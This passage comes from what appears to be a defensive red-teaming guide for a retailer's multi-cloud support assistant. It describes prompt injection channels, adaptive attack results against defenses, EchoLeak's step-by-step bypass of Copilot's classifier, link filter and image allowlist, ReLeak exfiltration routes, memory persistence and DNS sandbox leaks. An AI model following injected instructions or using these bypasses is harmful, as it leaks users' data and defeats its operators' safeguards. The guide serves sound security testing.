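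The testers can use harmless messages to check whether the protections still work after the switch. The rule about ending answers with "kettle" shows whether the fallback model receives the system prompt. To test the guardrail, the retailer adds an invented phrase, such as "blue teapot protocol", to its list of blocked phrases, and the testers send it down both routes. Microsoft attaches its content filters to individual deployments, so an Azure filter won't apply to a message sent to Bedrock. If the phrase gets through there, the fallback either has no equivalent guardrail or has one that the retailer forgot to update. The testers aren't trying to get past a safety filter, so AWS's ban on circumvention shouldn't apply.

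Fallback after a refusal is riskier than fallback after an outage because it gives a rejected message another chance. Suppose the main model blocks 98% of some class of attack, and the fallback blocks 90% of the attacks that the main model blocked. If the gateway retries every refusal, the attack success rate becomes:

2% + (98% × 10%) = 11.8%

A tester who checked only the retailer's main model, on Azure, would measure a 2% failure rate, but the whole system would fail almost six times as often.

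Retries have a legitimate use because classifiers also block harmless requests. On its own service, Anthropic offers automatic retries for some refusals but lets others stand. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a retry can go to an older model, such as from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5. Foundry doesn't support automatic retries, and on Bedrock customers send the retry themselves. Two applications that use the same model can therefore handle the same refusal differently, so testers have to read the gateway's retry rules as well as the provider's documentation.

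A retry can also repeat an action. If the application times out after issuing a refund and then restarts the whole request on Bedrock, the customer may get the money twice. Testers simulate that timeout with a test order and check that the refund tool rejects the second refund.

### How many combinations to test

A larger company that uses four models, three routes, three regions and two guardrail settings would have 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 configurations. Because a model can refuse an attack once and comply the next time, testers might run each attack 10 times. Trying 50 attacks this way against every configuration would take 72 × 50 × 10 = 36,000 calls.

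Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of settings appear together at least once. At least 12 configurations are necessary, because four models and three routes already form 12 pairs. Twelve are also enough:

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Region 1, guardrail on | Region 2, guardrail off | Region 3, guardrail on |
| Model 2 | Region 2, guardrail off | Region 3, guardrail on | Region 1, guardrail off |
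| Model 3 | Region 3, guardrail off | Region 1, guardrail on | Region 2, guardrail on |
| Model 4 | Region 1, guardrail off | Region 2, guardrail on | Region 3, guardrail off |

For example, every model is tested in every region, and every route is tested with the guardrail on and off. Running the same 50 attacks 10 times each now takes 12 × 50 × 10 = 6,000 calls.

The plan can miss a weakness that depends on three settings. Suppose Model 1 fails only on Route A with the guardrail off. The table includes Model 1 on Route A, but only with the guardrail on, so the testers would never see the failure. There are 24 combinations of model, route and guardrail, and the plan tests half of them. Covering every set of three settings would take at least 36 configurations, or 18,000 calls.

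Some combinations may not exist, such as a Claude deployment on Azure restricted to Europe, and removing them can leave pairs of settings untested. When a configuration fails, testers have to change one setting at a time to find the cause. A list of separate configurations also doesn't cover fallback, which is a move from one configuration to another. A sensible plan starts with the 12 configurations, adds those that handle the most customers or money, and tests each fallback separately.

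### Testing cost limits without flooding anyone

An attacker can harm the retailer simply by making the assistant do expensive work. Providers usually charge by the token, so testers can estimate the damage with a formula:

cost = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

LLM Gateway's *Azure Anthropic Provider*, a vendor's price page, lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A call with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost $0.0275, so the full set of 36,000 test calls would cost $990 and the smaller set of 6,000 would cost $165. In June 2026, Microsoft listed a default limit of 40 requests a minute for several Claude Opus models. At that rate, a single deployment would need 15 hours for the full set and two and a half hours for the smaller one. Saving time is therefore probably a stronger reason for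 pairwise testing than saving money.

An agent can turn one message into many calls. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to compare every kettle manual, and it takes 20 steps. Each step sends the whole conversation again, with another 5,000 tokens of manual added. The input totals 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050,000 tokens, which costs $5.25. Twenty answers of 500 tokens add $0.25, bringing the total to $5.50, or 200 times the cost of the ordinary call. Discounts for repeated input could reduce that considerably. Without them, even a modest volume of a thousand such messages a day would cost $5,500.

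Providers forbid denial-of-service tests, so testers measure the cost of one expensive message and multiply it to estimate the cost of an attack. To test the limits, they lower them instead of sending more traffic. With a test budget of $1, a few long requests should show whether the gateway stops spending, whether it stops in the middle of a 20-step task, and whether one customer can use up everyone's allowance. Testers can use a second customer account to check whether the limit applies to the person or only to the login.

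Rate limits on one cloud can shift spending to another. The Opus models limited to 40 requests also had a default limit of 40,000 tokens a minute. The ninth step of the kettle comparison alone would need 45,000, so Azure would presumably reject it. If the gateway treats that rejection as an outage, it sends the remaining steps to Bedrock, where the retailer pays for them under a separate quota. Testers can have the dummy server return the rate-limit message and check whether the gateway keeps one budget across both providers.

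## Testing for prompt injection

The gateway tests mostly use dummy servers and harmless messages. Prompt injection tests need the real model with its real system prompt, documents and tools, because anything else in the model's input can affect whether a planted instruction works. Microsoft allows these tests on Azure, but testers have to wait for AWS's reply before testing the Bedrock model.

### One stream of text

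Prompt injection is possible because instructions and information share one input. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens and calculates how likely each possible next token is. If *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the documents and tool results, it calculates:

P(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*)

The model processes sentences in *d* and *s* through the same calculation. Application code labels the parts, and vendors train their models to respect the labels. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarizes the vendors' documents as a ranking in which the developer's prompt outranks the user's message, while tool results, retrieved documents and uploaded files have no authority. Training makes a model more likely to follow this ranking, but nothing inside the model enforces it.

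### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection looks like the same mistake as SQL injection, since in both cases a system treats someone's data as an instruction. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a form, and a poorly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. The remedy for SQL injection is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the data separately.

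In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, calls comparing the two dangerous because it suggests that they have similar remedies. He thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed because language models can't separate data from commands. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

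The comparison with SQL injection still works well as a warning about scale. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, a security vendor's blog post, credits the NCSC with the comparison, and David C draws the same parallel. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and he fears that companies adding generative AI to most of their applications will repeat the pattern.

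The comparison also helps testers look for entry points, because in both cases they ask where the system could treat an outsider's text as an instruction. But it can mislead them into expecting one fix to close a finding.

### Listing the channels

The diagram in the test plan already marks each channel through which text enters the model's input, and who can write to it. Testers should check it against several complete prompts from the logs, which may contain text or images that nobody mentioned. Suppose the support assistant also accepts photos, looks up deliveries and keeps notes on past conversations. It then has at least eight channels:

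| Channel | Who can write to it | How a tester plants an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Any customer | Types it |
| Text pasted into the chat | Whoever wrote the text | Pastes in a test email that contains it |
| Photo of damaged goods | Any customer | Uploads a picture of a label with the instruction printed on it |
| Notes field on an order | Customers and warehouse staff | Fills in the field on a test order |
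| Product manual | The manufacturer, or anyone who can change the store | Adds a manual for an invented kettle |
| Returns policy | The retailer's staff | Edits a copy in a test store |
| Delivery status | The courier company | Has a dummy courier service return it |
| Notes on past conversations | Anyone whose text influenced an earlier conversation | Plants it in one session and looks for the effect in the next |

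Each channel needs its own test because a model can resist injection better in one than in another. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which training to recognize injections in tool results made early versions of a model more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted.

### Planting a marker and defining success

The testers then plant a harmless instruction in each channel, such as one to end the reply with a particular word. They use a different word for each channel so that they can tell which channel's instruction the model followed.

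The assistant might repeat a word planted in a kettle manual because a customer asked it to summarize the manual. To rule this out, the testers can plant an instruction that asks for something not found in the planted text. If the instruction is to end with the capital of Peru, "Lima" in an answer about kettles means that the model followed it. The testers also run the same conversation without the instruction, as a control.

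A model that follows an injected instruction to add a harmless word might still refuse one to pay out money. The next round therefore tests whether injected instructions can trigger actions, such as issuing a one-cent refund on a test order or sending a message to an address the testers control. Testers count an attack as successful only if the action appears in the test system's records, because the assistant can claim to have issued a refund when it hasn't. AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking agents, scores attacks similarly, using a program that checks what changed in the simulated environment.

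The testers should also note whether the assistant still answered the customer's own question, since a customer who gets a normal answer has no reason to report anything. Studies differ on whether an attack must meet this condition to count as a success. In the competition run for *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an attack scored only if the agent also completed the user's task, but the paper's automated attacks did not have to meet that condition.

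Automated scores need to be checked by hand. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to raise its score just by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defense. The researchers therefore verified their attacks manually.

### Varying the attempts

An injection attempt may fail only because it was poorly worded. Testers can vary the wording systematically using PIAtlas, the taxonomy Damianakis and Psounis present in *SoK*. It sorts injections into six classes by which part of the text the attacker changes while keeping the request the same. The table shows how often each class appeared in 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and in a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant.

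| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text appears to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to an inspector | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason given for complying | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or situation in which the model answers | 14% | 4% |
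| Output coercion | The form that the reply must take | 8% | 12% |

Most attacks combine classes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

The placement of the injected instruction also affects the result, especially in retrieved documents. If the instruction is on page 40 of a manual and the search returns page 3, the model never receives it, and the test is inconclusive rather than passed. Testers can also put the whole instruction in one message, spread it over several, or plant it early in a conversation and look for the effect later.

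A modest first round might cover eight channels, six classes, two placements and two patterns of turns, which gives 8 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 192 cases. Running each case five times gives 960 runs. If the assistant calls the model three times per run, that is 2,880 calls, which take 72 minutes at 40 requests a minute.

Testers then adapt their attacks based on why each attempt failed. They need to know whether the search did not return the passage, a guardrail blocked it, or the model received the instruction but did not follow it. Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a four-step loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the method. In their automated search for attacks, results usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Allowing 100 attempts for each of the 48 pairs of channel and class would take 14,400 calls, or six hours on Azure.

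For every attempt, the testers save the exact input the model received, including earlier turns, tool results and retrieved passages in their original order. They also save the reply, any tool calls, the guardrail's decision and the details of the model and route. An instruction may work only next to a particular passage, so the retailer needs that passage to reproduce the finding.

David C expects attackers to need several tries, so he advises companies to watch for failed tool calls and other early signs. After the test, the retailer can check whether anyone noticed the failed attempts.

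### Why web scanners and payload lists miss it

A web scanner finds forms and URL parameters, sends known test strings and looks for responses that reveal a flaw, such as a database error. This works for SQL injection because database commands follow a fixed grammar. But an injected instruction can be any sentence in any language the model handles, and a successful one may produce an ordinary, polite reply. David C likewise warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly.

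Scanners also tend to treat one response as final, but a model can ignore an instruction once and follow it the next time. In one scenario of Nasr and colleagues' competition, only 0.2% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. If each string had that chance of success, a scanner that sent 100 strings once each would find nothing 82% of the time.

The scanner may never reach the vulnerable channel, because it crawls the retailer's website on Azure and cannot detect that a manual on Google Cloud ends up in the model's input. Even if it could plant an instruction in the manual, the effect would appear in a different customer's chat, perhaps days later.

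Specialized tools that send lists of known injections come closer, but the lists are narrow and go out of date. Damianakis and Psounis found that the agent benchmarks researchers commonly use to test defenses, including AgentDojo, use only two to four of the six classes, and none uses scenario framing. The competition results in the table suggest a worse mismatch, because people who faced a working defense used obfuscation far more often than the benchmarks do. However, that comparison rests on a single competition, and people attacking an email assistant may not be typical attackers.

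### What adaptive attacks achieve

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

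The results below are for three defenses against prompt injection, tested on AgentDojo with an automated attack search limited to 800 queries per scenario. Spotlighting marks which text in the prompt is trusted and which is not. PIGuard is a separate detector that flags injections. MELON reruns the agent without the user's request and flags any tool call that appears in both runs.

| Defense | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
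|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

A tester who used only the fixed attack would have reported that GPT-5 Mini was secure even without a defense, but the adaptive search broke three quarters of the same scenarios. The medians exclude scenarios that the search never broke, so they make the harder targets look easier to break than they were.

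The 90% figure also depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, two of the defenses in the table stopped the attacks in about half the scenarios. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a drop few retailers would accept.

The competition had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. As a group, the participants succeeded in all 29 of the scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while a single run of the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A retailer that can afford only one or two testers should therefore have them use an automated search as well as write attacks by hand.

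Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI, their automated attacker, on two newer models: Qwen3.6-35B, whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI can rework a single known template, or try all 132 sub-techniques in its copy of PIAtlas and then rework the ones that fail. In both cases, a judge model diagnoses why attempts failed. They compared AutoPI with other attackers, two of which, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, were trained beforehand.

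| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B: attempts per scenario | Success | Claude Haiku 5.5: attempts per scenario | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 1 | 10.4% | 1 | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, one template | Up to 601 | 68.2% | Up to 601 | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, all sub-techniques | Up to 529 | 42.9% | Up to 529 | 6.2% |
| PIMiner | Up to 32 | 57.3% | Up to 50–200 | 5.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | Up to 41 | 84.1% | Up to 100 | 5.2% |

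Adapting the attack made as large a difference on Qwen as it had in 2025, but very little on Haiku, where the fixed template broke 4 of the 97 scenarios and hundreds of adaptive attempts raised that to 6. The paper's abstract gives a success rate on Haiku "between 20% and 50% higher" than that of rival attackers, but the counts behind that figure are 6 scenarios against 5, or 6 against 4 on a smaller set.

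Testers can no longer safely assume that an adaptive attacker will break nearly everything. The Haiku result is limited, though, because AutoPI's attacks came from the mid-sized Qwen model, and a stronger attacker or a crowd of people might have done better. The researchers did not test the strongest models available. A support assistant that followed an outsider's instruction in 6 of 97 situations would still have a serious vulnerability if one of those situations led to a refund.

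In *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) tried to find out which kinds of prompt injection work best. Wang wrote 250 prompts in ten categories and sent them to a simulated email assistant, first with no filter and then with three increasingly strict ones. Against the strictest filter, obfuscation had the highest success rate, at 76%, and role impersonation the lowest, at 12%. Wang counts a prompt as successful if it gets past the filter, regardless of what the model does next, so all ten categories score 100% when there is no filter.

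The study's highest figure, 97.6% for obfuscation combined with emotional manipulation, comes from a formula rather than a measurement:

combined rate = *A* + *B* − *A* × *B* + bonus

For two methods with success rates of 76% and 44%, the first three terms of the formula give 86.6%, and a bonus for how well the methods complement each other adds the other 11 points. Without the bonus, the formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent prompts gets through. But a single prompt that combines both methods has to get through with both present, and if the filter could catch either one independently, the chance of that would be 76% × 44% = 33%. Testers can use Wang's categories as a checklist, but the rates are a poor reason to leave any out.

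### Whether testers can cover the attack space

Testers cannot try every possible input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ texts of just 50 tokens. PIAtlas instead groups attacks into six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis derive the six classes from a simplified account of how a model comes to act on an instruction: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the situation and chooses a form of reply. An attacker can interfere with any of these steps.

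The paper compares its six classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and reports that none required a seventh class. However, the research team did the sorting itself and set aside 709 of the categories as being about something else, such as the attacker's goal. The team presents the six classes as a working approximation and would add another if it found attacks that did not fit.

Leaving out a class can make a system look safer than it is. Let *R* be the share of scenarios in which the system survives the best attack of a given class. Since an attacker can choose any class, the lowest *R* is what matters, and:

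lowest *R* among the classes tested ≥ lowest *R* among all classes

In a Google test that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one form of structural spoofing, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently didn't use it enough.

Automated attackers built for a high success rate often rely on a few methods. In Climbing the Hill, over 99% of the successful attacks against Qwen included a claim of authority. A retailer that responded by training or filtering against such claims might leave many other routes open. AutoPI's full sweep broke about half as many scenarios but succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 22 for the best rival. Testers should therefore report how many techniques worked as well as the success rate.

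Testing all six classes is feasible, but how much it proves depends on whether one attempt helps predict the results of others of the same kind. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that successful injections cluster by technique, so that a search starting near each cluster would find most of them. The evidence in *SoK* is mixed. When software grouped the benchmark templates by similarity, its groups matched the taxonomy about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. But templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques fell in the same group in only 0.3% of pairs, against 15% for random pairs. Wording seems to matter a great deal, and a technique that fails once may work when phrased differently. Three techniques that never succeeded in AutoPI's full sweep did succeed for one of its rivals.

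### Designing for injections that succeed

If testers can't try every attack, the retailer should design the assistant assuming that some will succeed. David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party.

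This rule, applied strictly, would stop the support assistant from issuing any refund after reading a manual, because the manufacturer has no right to issue one. The developers could get around this by having code check the order, the delivery record and the refund limit without using the model's judgment. Some tasks are harder to divide between code and the model. When Damianakis and Psounis replayed successful injections against three defenses that restrict the agent from outside the model, only 2.6% to 8.3% worked again, but the same defenses reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The injections were not adapted to the defenses, so an attacker who adapted them would probably succeed more often.

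On this view, testing is still useful, though it can't certify that a system resists injection. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". But one successful attack refutes a vendor's claim that its product stops prompt injection, and David C tells buyers to beware of such claims.

Tests can also find channels that the retailer can close completely. If the assistant follows an instruction in the notes field of an order but doesn't need that field, the developers can stop sending it to the model, which blocks injections through that field however they are worded.

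The retailer can use the number of attempts before the first success to judge its monitoring. An alert after 20 suspicious failures could stop many attacks if an attacker typically needs 110 attempts, but it would usually come too late if 13 are enough. The retailer can also repeat the test with the same budget after a model update to see whether resistance has changed, provided the testers adapt their attacks again instead of replaying the old ones.

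Once an instruction planted in a manual works reliably, testing more rewordings of it adds little. The testers should spend the remaining time on what the assistant can do under an attacker's instructions. They can test this even if every injection failed, by replacing the model's output in a test environment with the tool calls an attacker would want and seeing which ones the application carries out.

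## Testing what an injected instruction can reach: retrieval, tools and agents

If the support assistant follows whatever instruction the testers put in the planted manual, the testers need to find out what it can read, change and send on an attacker's behalf. That depends mostly on the code, permissions and web page around the model, which are far more predictable than the model itself.

### Excessive agency and the confused deputy

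Excessive agency is a weakness that lets a model's wrong output do damage. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies the term "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", whether that is an attack, a clumsy prompt or a poor model. The entry lists three root causes, which the 2026 edition keeps, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

| Cause | Possible example in the support assistant | How to test for it |
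|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The refund tool can also change the card that receives the money | List every function the model can call and compare the list with what the job needs |
| Excessive permissions | The order lookup only reads orders, but its identity can edit them | Use that identity directly to try an edit on a test order |
| Excessive autonomy | The assistant pays a large refund without anyone's approval | Request a refund above the limit and see whether it waits for a person |

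A developer can fix one cause and leave the others in place. CX Today's *When AI Agents Take Actions* describes an agent that only needs to read a balance but holds a token that also lets it edit the balance. If the developer hid the edit function from the model, anyone who stole the token could still use it to edit the balance.

The assistant can also become a confused deputy, a privileged program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a kettle manufacturer can't issue refunds from a retailer's account, but the retailer's assistant can. If the assistant reads the manufacturer's manual, an instruction injected there could cause it to issue a refund.

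An attacker may not need an injection. *The Meta AI account recovery incident wasn't just a chatbot problem*, by the security vendor Check Point, cites press reports that hackers claimed to have taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to change the email address on the target's account. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that take payments, where the result could be "a refund sent to the wrong party". Testers should therefore try a plain request for someone else's refund before more sophisticated attacks.

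### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

The attack was possible because Copilot put email from strangers into the same input as the company's private data. The attacker's email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that input and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia compares this to an unprivileged program getting a privileged one to fetch files for it, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

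To get the data out, the researchers had to overcome four obstacles:

| Obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | The filter missed links that gave the address on a separate line |
| The need for the user to click | The answer contained an image, which a browser loads automatically |
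| A list of sites from which the page could load images | Microsoft Teams was on the list, and one of its services would fetch any address it received |

The attack could reach anything in Copilot's input during that conversation, including earlier messages and any files Copilot had fetched. The victim had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email, but didn't have to open the email or click anything.

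Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no setting that would have protected them earlier, and Microsoft said no customers were affected. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

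Reddy and Gujral's claim that such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak seems too strong. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on Ravia's post of the same title, Willison (2025) counts a dozen products with similar leaks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one found in Copilot itself in February 2024. In that attack the victim had to click a link that carried hidden data, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove the need for a click.

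Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Testers can check for all three in an hour with the system diagram. But the check covers only data theft, and an assistant with no way to send data out could still pay a wrongful refund.

### ReLeak, from the same researchers

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot from the same research team, now part of Cato Networks. Each attack again starts with an email that stays in the inbox until an ordinary request leads Copilot to retrieve it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Hidden instructions could then expose the work emails, chats and files available to Copilot.

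Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* describes three attacks that sent data out by different routes. In one, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, relayed an image address containing the data to the attacker. In another, Copilot saved a file containing a link, and Microsoft's background processes followed the link within one to eight minutes, although the user never opened the file. In the last, Copilot ran code that contacted the attacker's server directly, even though the code sandbox blocked outgoing traffic according to Microsoft's documentation.

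The researchers reported these flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft patched them on September 17, November 11 and November 15, so the last fix came nearly three months after the last report. The researchers knew of no real attacks that used the flaws.

Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's EchoLeak patches added options to exclude outside email from some Copilot answers. ReLeak still began with such an email, so the underlying cause evidently remained. The list of approved image sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. A tester who checked every listed site for services that fetch content from other addresses might have found a relay there sooner.

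### Retrieval

Suppose the retailer's own staff also use the support assistant, and the document store holds supplier prices that customers must not see. The testers put a unique phrase in a staff-only test document, log in as a customer and ask questions related to its subject. They then read the passages that the search returned, not just the assistant's answer, because the model may have received the forbidden passage and left it out.

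The testers next remove a staff member's access and repeat the search every hour, because a search index often keeps its own copy of each document's permissions, which can lag behind the originals. They also check that the search takes the user's identity from the login rather than from the model, which could supply someone else's name.

Systems that serve several client companies need the same test between tenants. *Effective Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Torkura, 2026), a security vendor's guide to testing Bedrock, suggests looking for poorly separated sections of the index and weak filters on its records. Separation can also fail outside the index. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point found a shared channel between the isolated containers in which ChatGPT ran code for different accounts. The containers couldn't contact one another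 directly, but each could attach notes to items in the same internal software store and read notes left by others. In the demonstration, one account's agent used these notes to pass a victim's email to another account, a route OpenAI has since closed. Testers should therefore list everything that two tenants share, including caches, package stores and queues.

The testers measure how often the search returns a planted document. They might take 50 common kettle questions from the logs and count how many bring back the planted passage. An attacker can raise that number by covering many topics, as the EchoLeak email did. It was long and repeated its instructions under headings such as onboarding and leave, so that after the system split it into pieces, many different questions would each match one of them.

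Ravia also tried altering characters at random. In one OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, the altered text ended up further from the original than two unrelated phrases were from each other. A language model would probably still understand it. Aim Labs didn't use this method in EchoLeak because it didn't know which embedding model Copilot used. The retailer knows which embedding model its own system uses, so its testers can try the method.

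Finally, the testers delete the planted manual and run the 50 questions again. If the passage still comes back, deleting a poisoned document isn't enough to end an attack.

### Memory

An assistant that keeps notes between conversations can carry an injected instruction into later sessions, even if those sessions contain no new injection. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers CoSnitch, a 2026 attack that combined malicious links with lasting changes to Copilot's memory.

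To test persistence, the testers get the assistant to remember a harmless instruction, such as one to mention Lima, then start new sessions to see whether it still follows the instruction. They repeat the test after a logout, a password change and a switch to the fallback model. A password change locks out an intruder with a stolen login, but there is no reason to expect it to clear a stored note. The testers also check whether the customer can see and delete the note, and whether it ever affects another customer. Natanzi and Tang list contamination between users as a typical vulnerability of memory and recommend isolating each user's memory.

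### Tools and approvals

Testers start with a tool's arguments, which are the values the model fills in, such as an order number and an amount. They send the refund tool someone else's order, an order already refunded, a negative amount and an amount above the price paid.

Testers also try to split a refund. Suppose refunds above $50 need approval and a kettle cost $120. Three refunds of $40 would return the full price without approval, unless the tool adds up all refunds on the same order.

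The testers check three things at the approval step. The model must not be able to mark a refund as approved. The tool must pay exactly what the person approved, even if the model changes the amount afterward. The approval screen should take its facts from the order system, not from the model's summary.

The damage an injected instruction can do depends largely on the identity used for each tool call. If the refund tool runs under a service identity that can refund any order, only the tool's own checks protect other customers. If it instead runs with a short-lived token for the customer in the chat, the payment system can reject refunds on anyone else's orders. To find out which design is in use, the testers log in as one test customer and request a refund for another. According to Constantin, Steve Wilson of the OWASP project recommends keeping requests within the user's own identity, using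 read-only tools, placing a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

A confused deputy problem can also arise in AWS when a role trusts an AWS service without specifying which customer's account the service must be acting for. An outsider could then use the service to assume the role. Torkura advises testers to look for roles without that condition, and for roles that several agents or data stores share. A shared role lets an attacker who hijacks one agent use the access meant for another.

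Testers need to check whether traffic can leave the sandbox of any tool that runs code, because documentation can be wrong, as in ReLeak. They run a short program in the sandbox that tries to contact their own server by web request and by DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A DNS lookup can carry data in the requested name, even where a firewall blocks web connections. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that prompt injection exposed customer data from Salesforce's agents in this way.

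### Tool servers

Many developers now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool server sends the application a list of its tools with a description of each, and the application usually puts those descriptions in the model's input. Each description is therefore another channel for prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang treat control over tool descriptions as a separate attacker capability.

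Suppose the retailer replaces its delivery lookup with an MCP server that the courier company runs. To check provenance, the testers establish who publishes the server, who can update it, and whether the retailer has a copy of the tool descriptions it approved. They then change a tool description on a dummy server. The application should detect the change and stop using the tool until someone reviews the new description.

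To check permissions, the testers list the credentials the courier's server receives. It should get a token that works only for delivery lookups, and should reject tokens issued for other services, as the protocol's authorization rules require. The testers also check whether one tool can influence another by adding an instruction to the dummy server's description to put a marker word in the refund tool's "reason" field. If the word appears there, the courier can affect refunds without access to the refund tool.

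### Links, code and queries in the output

Any software that processes the model's answer automatically can carry out an attack. The testers give the retailer's web page answers that contain links, images, web code and form fields, each with a different address on a server they control, so a request to an address shows which kind of content got through. They try every link format the page accepts, because the filter in the EchoLeak case recognized only the most common one.

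Timing also affects the result. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes a 2026 attack in which Copilot's page acted on an image tag while the answer was still arriving, and the image address sent the stolen data out through Bing. A test that pastes in a finished answer would miss this, so testers have to deliver answers in small pieces, as the real model does.

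If the application passes model output to a database, a spreadsheet or a command line, the testers send each one harmless special characters and check whether it treats them as commands. The safest way to fix a leak is to remove the feature that causes it. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed one in its assistant Amazon Q by no longer displaying links. A support assistant that sends customers to a returns form could keep links if code builds them from a short list, so that the model picks a page without writing the address itself.

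### From a planted manual to a refund

The testers can now follow one attack across two clouds. They add a manual for an invented kettle to the document store on Google Cloud. The manual contains an instruction to refund one cent on a test order. They then log in as a different test customer and ask the assistant how to clean the kettle.

| Step | What happens | Control that would break the chain |
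|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload | Someone adds the manual to the store on Google Cloud | Only a named publishing process can write to the store |
| 2. Indexing | The search index copies the manual's text | A person approves documents from outside before indexing |
| 3. Retrieval | The kettle question returns the planted passage | Once a conversation has retrieved an outside document, code disables the refund tool |
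| 4. Model output | The Azure-hosted model requests a refund | A guardrail detects the instruction, or the model ignores it |
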